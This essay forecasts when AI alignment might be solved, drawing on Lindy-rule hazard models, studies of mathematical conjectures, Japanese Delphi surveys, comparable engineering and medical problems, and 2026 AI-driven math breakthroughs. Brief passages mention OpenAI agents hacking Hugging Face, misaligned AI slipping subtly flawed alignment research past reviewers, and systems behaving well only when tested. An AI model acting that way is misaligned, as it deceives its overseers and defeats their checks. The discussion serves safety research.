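A thousandfold increase would mean about 3.4 million researcher-years of work, but someone who began at 1/300 would put the chance of a solution at only 26%. This is because each 1% rise in effort counts as one trial, so going from 3,400 researcher-years to 34,000 adds as many trials as going from 34,000 to 340,000. The Lindy rule applied to plain researcher-years gives 99% even for a hundredfold increase. AI labor therefore makes the choice between the two units far more important than it was when only people did research.

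Computing power is another possible measure. Davidson used an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. Total AI researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he inferred that one doubling of research was equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computing power. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in computing power would be equivalent to a 52% increase in total research, or 42 more trials. But the ratio comes from training image classifiers, before AI systems did much research of their own, and could be far off for AI systems doing alignment research.

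Human-equivalent years may overstate what AI labor contributes. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people would, and duplication would then no longer cancel out. Davidson also notes that his preferred trial leaves out the benefits of spreading research over a longer period. A million AI systems working for a week can't wait for the results of one experiment before planning the next, as a smaller group can over several years.

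Alignment research has an additional difficulty because the AI systems doing the work may be misaligned. In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI system with bad aims could produce alignment research that looks sound but contains errors people would need to find. If human reviewers can check only a fixed amount of work each year, a hundredfold increase in AI output might add few useful trials. A cautious forecaster could count only results checked by people or by methods they already trust. The uncounted AI labor might still bring AGI sooner.

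## Whether the chance of a solution stays constant

Counting effort corrects for how many people are working on a problem, but still assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. Later attempts should be less likely to succeed if researchers try their best ideas first, and more likely if they build on each other's tools. Data on mathematical conjectures fit a constant chance of a solution of between 0.6% and 1% a year, but they fit some rising and falling rates about as well.

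### Four patterns

Sometimes the hazard rate is constant and known. About one in 690 random 300-digit numbers is prime, so someone testing them at random has the same chance of finding a prime on each try, even after a hundred failures. More often the rate is constant but unknown. Suppose every material Edison tried as a filament had about the same chance of working. He didn't know what that chance was, so he had good reason to lower his estimate of it as the failures mounted.

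The chance of a solution truly falls when researchers use up the easy ideas. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured the knowledge in 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, using an index of how much the network of citations between papers reduces uncertainty. The number of papers grew exponentially while the index grew roughly linearly, so the average new paper added less and less. They acknowledge that the index is new and not yet widely accepted. If they are right, each 1% rise in the total number of papers adds about the same amount of knowledge, which is a reason to count trials in 1% rises, as Davidson does.

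The rate rises as tools and partial results accumulate. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within a few days, related techniques had led to solutions of other important problems. The rate also rises when a problem needs several steps in order. A new tool can raise the rate suddenly. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI helped to solve dozens of open problems within a few months of 2026.

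### How a constant rate gives a falling estimate

Ord worked out what happens when the rate is constant but unknown. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the hazard rate is some constant k, and that every value from 0 to a maximum K is equally likely. For a given k, the survival function is e^(−kt). The forecaster's own survival function is the average of these curves:

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−kt) dk = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

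As t grows, the exponential term vanishes and leaves 1/(Kt). This is a power law with an exponent of 1, like the median version of the Lindy rule. The estimated hazard rate is −S′/S, or

1/t − K/(e^(Kt) − 1)

which soon comes close to 1/t. If K is 20% a year, the estimate is 10% at the start, 3.7% after 26 years and 1% after a century. The real rate stays the same throughout, as in the worked example with two hypotheses.

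This pattern lasts only if the forecaster allows for rates arbitrarily close to zero. If the rate were known to be at least 1% a year, the estimate would level off at 1% instead of continuing to fall. The median further wait, which otherwise grows with the problem's age, could then never exceed 69 years. This floor makes little difference until a problem has been open for a long time. For alignment, at 26 years, it would raise the Lindy forecast for the next decade only from 28% to 35%. Nobody has grounds for such a floor, since alignment may have no solution.

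### When the real rate changes

Ord then lets the real rate change as a power of time, k·t^β, where the forecaster knows β but not k. If β is 1, for example, the rate doubles when the problem's age doubles. The same averaging gives, for large t,

S(t) ≈ (β + 1)/(K·t^(β+1))

This is another power law, with an exponent of β + 1, so the estimated rate is about (β + 1)/t. A forecaster can therefore be certain that the real rate is rising and still be right to lower the estimate each year. If β is 1, the estimate for alignment falls from 7.7% a year at age 26 to 5.6% at age 36, even though the real rate, whatever it is, rises 38% over that decade.

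If the rate rises exponentially, the effect disappears, because the survival function also falls exponentially and further failure no longer lowers the estimate. Ord suggests that this is why people don't become more likely to live another decade as they age. Counting plain researcher-years in an exponentially growing field also removes the effect.

The table applies these patterns to alignment. The middle column uses Ord's uniform prior with a high maximum. The last column uses S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/299)^(β+1)), which keeps the median wait, as judged in 2000, at 299 years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies this median.

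| How the real rate changes | Ten-year chance, uniform prior | Ten-year chance, median wait of 299 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/√t | 15% | 3.9% |
| Constant | 28% | 3.0% |
| Rises in proportion to t | 48% | 0.7% |
| Rises in proportion to t² | 62% | 0.1% |
| Grows 30% a year | 93% | Practically 0 |

A rising rate raises the forecast in one column and lowers it in the other. If the median stays at 299 years, a rising rate puts most of the chance of success in later centuries. Someone who thinks alignment research is accelerating should therefore forecast an earlier solution only if the acceleration also shortens the total wait they expected.

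### What happened to 144 conjectures

Mathematical conjectures are useful for studying this question because they have fairly clear start and end dates. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, took up the question after New Scientist used 18 solved problems to forecast when someone would settle P versus NP, a question about the limits of efficient computation. Readers objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out the ones that take longest, so Hisano and Sornette included open problems. They started with about 160 conjectures listed on Wikipedia and could date 144 of them. Of those, 60 were solved and 84 were still open in January 2012.

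Many conjectures with short or middling waits seemed to be missing from the list, so they excluded conjectures that were solved in less than 20 years or had been open for less than 20. They then simulated the history of mathematics. The rate of new conjectures grew 2% a year, as on the real list, and each conjecture received a random time to proof. They adjusted the distribution of those times until the simulated list resembled the real one, including its ratio of 42 solved conjectures to 80 open ones above the 20-year cut-off.

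A constant rate of 0.01 a year fitted well. So did three other distributions, and with so few conjectures the differences in fit were not significant. Hisano and Sornette preferred the constant rate because it was simplest. But the parameters they fitted imply quite different forecasts for old problems:

| Fitted distribution | Hazard rate | Chance of a solution in ten years, at age 26 | Same, at age 100 |
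|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Lognormal | Rises for about 25 years, then falls | 11% | 8% |
| Inverse Gaussian | Rises for most of a century, then levels off | 13% | 20% |
| Burr type III | Falls almost from the start | 11% | 4% |

For a problem as old as alignment, the choice hardly matters. For a century-old problem, it changes the forecast by a factor of five.

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) is a similar study for AI Impacts, based on conjectures collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. Bergal used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard way to draw a survival curve when some cases are still open. Each time a conjecture is solved, the curve drops by its share of those still open and observed at that age. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fitted her survival curve.

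The two results differ more than they appear to, because Hisano and Sornette's 100 years is a mean wait and Bergal's figure is a half-life. A mean of 100 years corresponds to a half-life of 69 years and a 9.5% chance of a solution in ten years. Bergal's half-life corresponds to a mean of 169 years, a rate of 0.6% a year, and a 5.8% chance of a solution in ten years.

Part of the gap probably comes from the different fitting methods. Hisano and Sornette matched the ratio of solved to open conjectures and allowed for growth in the number posed, while Bergal used a spreadsheet function to fit a line through the whole survival curve. That function gives every point equal weight, even those at the far end, which are based on very few conjectures. If those conjectures were unusually hard, they would have lengthened the half-life. The lists also date from different years.

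### Missing conjectures and extra mathematicians

Both studies used conjectures that people remember. A conjecture that someone proves within a year or two rarely gets a name or an encyclopedia entry, and a conjecture may become famous because it is hard. Both biases make the measured rate too low. But Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the measured rate for old conjectures too high. Together these biases could make a falling rate look constant, because the sample would leave out many conjectures that were solved quickly and many old ones that were never solved.

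Growth in mathematics also makes the waits of solved conjectures look too short. If the number of new conjectures grows 2% a year, most conjectures are young, so few can have had long waits. Hisano and Sornette show that the waits of solved conjectures then follow the true distribution multiplied by e^(−0.02τ), where τ is the wait. If the true chance of a solution were 1% a year, it would seem to be 3% among solved conjectures, and their average wait would be 33 years instead of 100.

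This makes studies of solved problems hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues listed 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant trend in how long the proofs had taken, which they saw as evidence of a steady pace of discovery. The median wait on their list is about 33 years, less than half the shorter half-life above. They left out open and disproved conjectures, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence about the chance that an open problem will be solved.

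More mathematicians could also mean more work on each conjecture. The chance of a solution per year might then stay constant while the chance per year of work falls, because the extra people make up for the loss of easy ideas. Or each conjecture may have received about the same attention throughout, because the number of conjectures grew about as fast as the world's population, which Hisano and Sornette use as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. They acknowledge that the number of mathematicians probably grew faster than the population. Solutions accumulated faster than conjectures, at 3.5% a year, which could mean that mathematicians were getting better at solving them or only that the early conjectures needed time. Hisano and Sornette conclude that this growth essentially hides the true distribution.

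### Each problem is solved only once

Even a complete list of conjectures would leave a deeper problem, which statisticians call an identification problem. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* illustrates it with a medical trial in which an undiscovered genetic factor divides the patients into two equal groups. In the untreated arm, one group has a constant hazard rate of 0.5 and the other a constant rate of 0.1. The average rate falls from 0.3 at the start to 0.15 after five units of time and 0.11 after ten, because the high-risk patients tend to die sooner. No patient's own risk has changed, but a researcher who couldn't observe the genetic factor would see the same data if the patients were identical and each one's risk had fallen.

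Mathematicians solve the easier problems first, so the solution rate among the remaining problems drops even if each problem's own rate is constant. It can drop even if each problem's own rate is rising.

Labor economists face the same problem with unemployment. The longer people have been out of work, the less likely they are to find a job in the next month. Their skills may be fading, or the most employable people may already have found jobs. *The Composition of Wage Differentials between Migrants and Natives* (2013) fitted a standard model to data on unemployed workers, and their chances of finding a job seemed to fall over time. The fall disappeared once the model allowed for hidden differences between workers. Such results can depend heavily on the distribution assumed for those differences.

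Bhagia (2023), in *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity*, avoided assuming a shape by comparing American workers who had more than two months' notice of a layoff with similar workers who had one to two months. Those with longer notice were 7 percentage points more likely to leave unemployment in the first 12 weeks, mostly because more of them went straight to a new job. After that they were less likely to leave, and Bhagia infers that more of the employable workers among them had already left. She estimates that changes in who was still unemployed explained a quarter of the 43.6% drop in the exit rate over the first five months. After five months, each worker's own chances of leaving rose until unemployment benefits ran out and then stayed level, while the observed rate kept falling.

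Economists can also follow one person through several spells of unemployment, but a conjecture is solved only once. A comparison like Bhagia's might be possible if AI systems worked through one list of conjectures and left a similar list alone. If the conjectures still open on the first list were then solved at a lower rate than those on the second, that would suggest that they had differed in difficulty all along. Alignment is a single problem with no solution so far, so we can't use its record to tell the explanations apart.

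### What a falling rate means for new work

In the worked example with an easy and a hard hypothesis, the estimated chance of solving alignment fell from 5.5% a year in 2000 to 1.7% at the end of 2026. If only the estimate fell and the real chance stayed the same, a year of research in 2027 is as likely to succeed as one in 2000, and the forecaster in 2000 was too hopeful. If the real chance fell by that much, a year of research is now less than a third as likely to succeed as it was in 2000.

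The chance of success in the coming year is 1.7% whether researchers have used up the good ideas within current approaches or alignment was always this hard, so a funder should pay the same for that year in either case. The explanation matters more for choosing what to fund. If the good ideas within current approaches have run out, paying for new approaches could restore some of the lost chance. If alignment was always this hard, no chance has been lost, and more work of the existing kind is as useful as it ever was.

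Forecasters can also count the same failures twice. The Lindy forecast of 28% for the next decade already reflects 26 years without a solution. A forecaster who lowers it to 15% because the easy ideas are gone needs separate evidence that the real rate is falling, such as signs that each new researcher contributes less than the last.

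## Setting the first-trial probability from comparable problems

The first-trial probability has to come from other problems, and it affects the alignment forecast more than the 26 failures do. The problems most like alignment support a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1% to 7.4% chance of a solution in the ten years after 2026.

### From a share of problems to a first-trial probability

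Davidson lists several reference classes, each of which shares some feature with the new problem that might affect its difficulty. He uses data or judgment to estimate or bound the first-trial probability from each class, then weights the results by how relevant each class seems. He prefers using several weak arguments from different classes to relying on one.

The second step needs a conversion, because historical data rarely give the chance of success in the first year. More often they give the share q of problems that people solved within n years. With one virtual success, the chance of success in the first n trials is n/(N − 1 + n). Setting this equal to q and solving for N gives

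N = 1 + n(1 − q)/q

In an example with invented data, Davidson supposes that people solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years. The first-trial probability is 1/N, where N is 1 + 20 × 0.75/0.25, or 61. If the chance of success within 50 years is 5%, N is 951. When this chance is small, halving it roughly doubles N, so the estimate is least reliable for the hardest problems.

The first-trial probability also depends on which feature of the data the forecaster matches. For mathematical conjectures, Davidson uses about 1/170, the constant yearly rate implied by Bergal's half-life of 117 years. Choosing the value that makes the formula give a 50% chance of a solution within 117 years yields 1/118. This is higher because the formula's yearly chance falls as failures accumulate, so it must start higher to reach 50% in the same time. For alignment, the two values give ten-year forecasts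 of 4.9% and 6.5%.

### Davidson's four classes for AGI

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious technical field | 11 past advances, with a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Two in 10,000 years | Below 1/130 | Some |
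| High-impact technologies that fields are now pursuing | About ten, with fewer than 0.5 expected per decade | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Half-life of 117 years | About 1/170 | Least |

The 11 advances come from a supplement to Davidson's report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. For example, chemists went from Lavoisier's first list of elements in 1789 to Mendeleev's periodic table in 1871, and medicine went from folk remedies for infection in 1900 to most of today's classes of antibiotics by 1962. Given that record, Davidson thinks it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of reaching a central goal in 100 years, which gives the floor of 1/3000. His conservative estimate corresponds to a 25% chance in 100 years and his optimistic one to a 50% chance in 50 years.

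The next two classes only set upper limits. Davidson counts the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as the only transformative developments so far. Two in 10,000 years is a rate of 1/5,000 a year. If such events are more likely in years of rapid technological progress, recent years get a much larger share of the probability, and the limit rises to 1/130. The class of current projects is a check on the method, because a forecaster who gave each of ten projects a generous chance would predict more breakthroughs per decade than have been observed. If the forecaster expects fewer than 0.25 breakthroughs per decade, rather than fewer than 0.5, the limit drops from 1/100 to 1/300.

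Davidson didn't use a formula to combine the classes into his range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and he called all the arguments fairly weak. His reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality and cheap gold from lead, and the wait between the first idea for a machine and a working one. Epoch AI warns that the choice of classes makes a very big difference to the result. For example, Davidson's list counts aviation from 1900 to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969, so a forecaster who treated that one case as typical would set N at 70. One reviewer counted from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which would put N above 2,000.

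### What a list of successes leaves out

Davidson chose his 11 advances knowing that all of them had succeeded. In many cases nobody had set the goal at the start. No physicist in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model of particle physics, so the 75 years until 1970 don't measure how long people take to reach a goal. Solar power is on the list because panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity in 2017, but nobody had set that goal when the first panel appeared in 1881.

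The conversion formula shows how much the missing failures could matter. If half of all such goals succeed within 75 years, N is 76. Now suppose that for every advance on the list, there were others that people pursued for 75 years and never reached:

| Forgotten failures per success | Share reached within 75 years | First-trial probability | Alignment in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/76 | 9.0% |
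| 1 | 1/4 | 1/226 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/376 | 2.4% |
| 9 | 1/20 | 1/1426 | 0.7% |

Davidson cuts his conservative estimate by a factor of three for this bias, which is about right if there was one forgotten failure for each success. He doesn't cut further because a field that keeps working on a goal for decades has probably found something promising, which makes AGI more like the successes than a random ambition would be. This argument is weaker for alignment, where people may keep working despite little progress because failure would be dangerous.

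A better correction is to use lists of predictions written in advance, because they include the failures. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half had occurred by then, which puts N above 34. In computing and communications, about 80% had occurred, which puts N at about 9. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of a large set of American predictions had come true or were coming true, and that experts did little better than anyone else.

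The best data come from Japan, where officials have surveyed experts about every five years since 1971 on which technological goals would be reached in the following 30 years. Panels later judged whether each goal had been reached. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering [未来工学研究所], 2011) gives the share of goals reached about 20 years after each survey. The first-trial probabilities below come from applying the formula to those shares.

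| Survey | Fully realized | First-trial probability | At least partly realized | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 1/52 | 64% | 1/12 |
| 1977 | 21% | 1/76 | 84% | 1/5 |
| 1982 | 20% | 1/81 | 71% | 1/9 |
| 1987 | 16% | 1/106 | 71% | 1/9 |
| 1992 | 10% | 1/181 | 68% | 1/10 |

The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) rechecked 1,596 goals, mostly from 1997 and 2001, and again found that about 70% were at least partly realized. But partial realization is a loose standard. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that by the end of 2009 the panels considered artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process to be partially realized. By that standard someone could call alignment partially realized today, so only the share of goals fully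 realized is useful for forecasting a solution.

That column falls from 28% to 10%, but not necessarily because research slowed. The lists also changed, with goals that experts expected soon making up 24% of the 1971 list and only 2% of the 1992 list. The 1992 survey is the closest comparison to alignment because nearly all of its goals were at least moderately distant when experts named them.

These lists still have two biases. Experts listed goals they thought might be achieved within 30 years, so the lists leave out many that looked hopeless, and the rates are too high for a problem that might have been one of those. Some listed goals failed only because another technology made them pointless, which makes the rates too low. Yokoo gives this reason for around 30% of the unrealized goals from the 1987 and 1992 surveys. Removing them from the 1992 list raises the first-trial probability only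 from 1/181 to about 1/162.

### Problems that resemble alignment

Nobody has compiled a list of problems like alignment, so a forecaster has to choose the cases. The ones below come from four fields. When a case is dated from a survey, people had usually wanted the result since before the survey.

| Problem | Counted from | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing people on the Moon | 1961, Kennedy's speech | Reached in 1969 | 8 |
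| Cloning animals from body cells | 1971 survey | Reached; Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997 | 26 |
| Fusion power plant | 1951, first American program | Not reached | 75+ |
| Room-temperature superconductors in wide industrial use | 1992 survey | Not reached by 2009 | 17+ |
| Encryption without a shared secret key | 1974, Ralph Merkle's proposal | Reached in 1977 | 3 |
| Proof that an operating-system kernel is correct | 1969, Tony Hoare's rules for such proofs | Reached in 2009 | 40 |
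| Stopping an untrusted program from leaking data | 1973, Butler Lampson's paper | No general solution | 53+ |
| Quick development of large, error-free software | 1992 survey | Not reached by 2009 | 17+ |
| Polio vaccine | 1938, American fundraising campaign | Reached in 1955 | 17 |
| Eradication of smallpox | 1959, global program | Reached by 1980 | 21 |
| HIV vaccine | 1984, identification of the virus | Not reached | 42+ |
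| Preventing the spread of cancer within the body | 1977 survey | Not reached by 2009 | 32+ |
| Whether a blind person given sight could recognize shapes known by touch | 1688, William Molyneux's letter | Largely answered by experiment in 2011 | 323 |
| What justifies reasoning from past to future | 1739, David Hume | No agreed answer | 287+ |
| What makes an action right | About 400 BC, Greek philosophers | No agreed answer | 2,400+ |

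Engineering goals resemble alignment because trained specialists with budgets are trying to make something work. Success is harder to recognize in alignment, because a misaligned system might pass its tests, whereas everyone could see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon. Engineers also usually knew the relevant physics before they started, and the Moon landing took only eight years partly because rockets already existed. For engineering goals, a forecaster can use the 1992 survey, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/181, instead of the handful of cases above.

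Cloning took 26 years from its first appearance in the surveys, as long as alignment has now been open. According to Yokoo, experts surveyed just before Dolly was announced expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, so their forecast did not help in recognizing that a solution was close.

Computer security and software verification are probably the closest match to alignment in the kind of guarantee they need. A secure system has to withstand inputs that an adversary designed to break it, which ordinary testing can't establish. Developers of advanced AI may face the same difficulty if a system behaves well only when it detects a test. The record in these fields is mixed. A full proof for seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, came 40 years after Hoare's rules. Experts in 1992 expected error-free large software by 2009, but it didn't arrive, and Yokoo lists technical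 difficulty as the reason.

The main argument against comparing alignment to computer security is that outside attackers keep adapting, so security may never be finished, while AI developers create the system they are worried about and might train it not to become an adversary. But software engineers can write down what a kernel should do, and nobody has a comparable specification of what an AI system should want. A neural network's behavior also isn't written in lines of code that a theorem prover could check one by one. If a quarter of security problems are solved within 40 years, the first-trial probability is 1/121. The quarter is a guess. Half of the listed cases succeeded in that time, but the guess is lower because successful inventions are easier to remember.

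Medicine is also a good comparison because doctors, like people who train neural networks, intervene in systems that nobody designed part by part, and they often learn that a treatment works before they understand why. Medical goals also show how long a problem can appear to be nearly solved. In the 1977 survey, experts expected that by 1993 there would be a way to prevent cancer from spreading. In 1982, 1987 and 1992, their earliest forecasts were 1999, 2002 and 2007, and in 2009 they expected a drug by 2023. Each of these forecasts was for 14 to 17 years ahead.

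Alignment research is easier than medicine in some ways, because researchers can copy a model, inspect every number inside it and repeat an experiment thousands of times in a day. But AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, whereas a vaccine that works in this year's patients will mostly work in next year's. Two of the four medical goals in the table were achieved within 50 years. Polio and smallpox are among medicine's most famous successes, so a quarter is again a more cautious estimate for the whole class, and it gives a first-trial probability of 1/151.

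Philosophy is a relevant comparison if a solution requires an answer to what AI systems should value, or what counts as a person's real intention when their wishes conflict. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition was an attempt to answer such a question. Philosophers have worked on some of these questions for more than 2,000 years without agreeing. If 5% of them get an accepted answer within a century of serious work, N is 1,901.

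This class may be biased towards failure, the opposite of the problem with Davidson's list. Bertrand Russell observed in 1912 that once people can get definite knowledge about a subject, they stop calling it philosophy. This happened to physics and psychology, and neuroscientists took up Molyneux's question. The questions still called philosophy are the ones nobody could settle. Engineers can also often avoid a philosophical question. Parents bring up decent children without a theory of what makes actions right, and language models learned much about human values without one.

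### A range for alignment

The weights below assume the target is a method that keeps a fixed class of AI system from exceeding a maximum failure rate. Engineering and security deserve the most weight for that target, but philosophy deserves some because someone has to decide what counts as a failure.

| Class | Assumed record | First-trial probability | Weight | Alignment in the next ten years |
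|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10% in 20 years | 1/181 | 30% | 4.6% |
| Security and verification | 25% in 40 years | 1/121 | 30% | 6.4% |
| Medicine | 25% in 50 years | 1/151 | 20% | 5.4% |
| Philosophy | 5% in 100 years | 1/1901 | 20% | 0.5% |

The forecaster can average either the classes' first-trial probabilities or their values of N. Averaging the probabilities gives a first-trial probability of 1/180 and a ten-year forecast of 4.7%. Averaging the values of N gives 1/501 and 1.9%, because the single large N for philosophy dominates the average. If the classes are competing views of what sort of problem alignment is, the forecaster should average the probabilities, since the chance of success in the first year is then the weighted average of the chances under each view.

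The estimate of 1/180 is probably still too high. The experts in the Japanese surveys left out goals that seemed out of reach, and the cautious guesses for security and medicine may not be cautious enough. Dividing the estimate by up to three, the factor Davidson uses, gives a value between 1/180 and 1/540. His central estimate for AGI, 1/300, is in that range and is a reasonable choice for alignment too. It gives a 3.0% chance of a solution within ten years.

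Values above 1/100 are hard to defend because they would require alignment to have looked easier in 2000 than the typical goal on the 1987 or 1992 lists, whose goals experts had chosen as achievable within a generation. Values below 1/1000 are possible, but with the figures in the table they require giving philosophy more than 90% of the weight. That leaves 1/1000 to 1/100, the same range Davidson chose for AGI from mostly different evidence.

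Moving weight among engineering, security and medicine changes the forecast little, because their separate forecasts all lie between 4.6% and 6.4%. Dividing the average by three to correct for selection bias lowers the forecast from 4.7% to 1.7%. How far alignment depends on philosophy matters most. The forecast is 5.5% with no weight on philosophy problems and 0.5% with all the weight on them. Someone who would accept a tested method for models like those of 2026 can reasonably stay near 5.5%, but someone who thinks alignment is unsolved until people know which values to give a superintelligence should be much closer to 0.5%.

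## Old problems solved suddenly by new methods

Forecasters who use a base rate from past problems assume that research will keep working roughly as it used to. But sometimes a new method solves a long-open problem within a year or two. In 2026 this happened to dozens of famous mathematical problems at once, as AI systems raised the yearly chance of solving one from about 1% to more than 50%. A forecaster who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a much smaller jump has begun in alignment research should raise the forecast chance of a solution within ten years from 3.0% to about 9%.

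### Three earlier breaks

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. For three centuries mathematicians proved this for particular values of n. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet showed that the whole claim would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are defined by a kind of cubic equation. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of enough of that conjecture to imply Fermat's claim in 1993, and he and Richard Taylor repaired a gap in the proof the next year.

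In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a closed three-dimensional space must be topologically equivalent to a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In papers posted in 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman proved that it must. He used Ricci flow, an equation that evens out a shape's curvature much as heat spreads through metal. Richard Hamilton had introduced it in 1982.

Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. Christian Anfinsen argued in his 1972 Nobel lecture that the sequence determines the shape, but for decades nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the sequence. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known structures, came close to laboratory accuracy on about two thirds of the proteins in the field's blind test.

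A forecaster who knew only the age of each problem would have given these chances of a solution in the coming year:

| Problem | Posed | Breakthrough | Lindy rule, a year before | First-trial probability 1/300, a year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1637 | 1993 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 2002 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Protein structure prediction | 1972 | 2020 | 2.1% | 0.3% |

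These low figures were not necessarily mistakes. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred old problems a 1% chance of being solved in a given year, about one should be solved every year, and people will remember that one.

A forecaster who knew when the winning method appeared could have made much better predictions. If the count for Fermat's theorem restarts with Ribet's result, the Lindy rule gives 14% for 1993. For Poincaré's conjecture, a restart in 1982 gives 5%, and for protein structure, a restart in 2018, when the first AlphaFold won the blind test, gives 50%. But we know these restart dates only in hindsight. Several approaches to the Riemann hypothesis also looked promising for decades, and a forecaster who restarted the count for each would have been far too hopeful every time.

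### What happened in 2026

On May 20, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had refuted a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), this was the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

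In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

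In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. P versus NP remains open, because 3-SAT could be solvable in less than exponential time and still have no efficient algorithm.

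The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge released a proof on November 20. He had built it with Claude over about 41 days, according to Hutchison (2026) in *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began the search in an easier setting, then moved to one where he might combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end of the proof. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the organizations that maintain Lean and its main library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will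 Change Everything*.

| Problem | Posed | Lindy rule, a year before | First-trial probability 1/300, a year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | 3.7% | 0.3% |

In late 2025, the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been open for 26 years, and alignment will have been open for just as long at the end of 2026.

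Watching partial progress would have given little extra warning. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line within the strip that might contain them. In early October OpenAI released a proof that none lie in the outer quarter of that strip. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) quote the mathematician Frank Calegari in *On mass-produced math* as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis. The full proof followed about six weeks later.

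### How much the rate changed

Four famous cases could be luck. To measure the broader trend, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and recorded when each one was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Before 2026, the record fits the rate of about 0.01 a year from the studies of conjectures. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, from 100 problems, is fewer than one a year. At that rate, six months should have produced

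100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 solutions

The actual number was 64 times as high. If solutions had arrived independently at the old rate, the chance of 32 or more in six months would have been below one in 10⁴⁵, and the chance of even four would have been only about 0.2%.

A constant hazard rate of λ per year leaves a fraction e^(−λ/2) of the problems unsolved after six months. For that fraction to be 68%, λ must be 0.77, which gives any given problem a 54% chance of being solved within a year. This rate is an average over the first six months, and the remaining problems are probably harder than the solved ones, so projecting it far ahead would be a mistake.

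Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in the results that OpenAI released in October. This evidence counts against explaining the wave by AI systems being mainly good at finding counterexamples, which resembles a search and is often easy to check.

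For the October release, OpenAI ran its model on about 4,000 problems, and it produced solutions or progress on 372 (9.3%). According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions (about 5.9% of the problems tried) and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Three proofs were soon withdrawn and 14 needed repairs.

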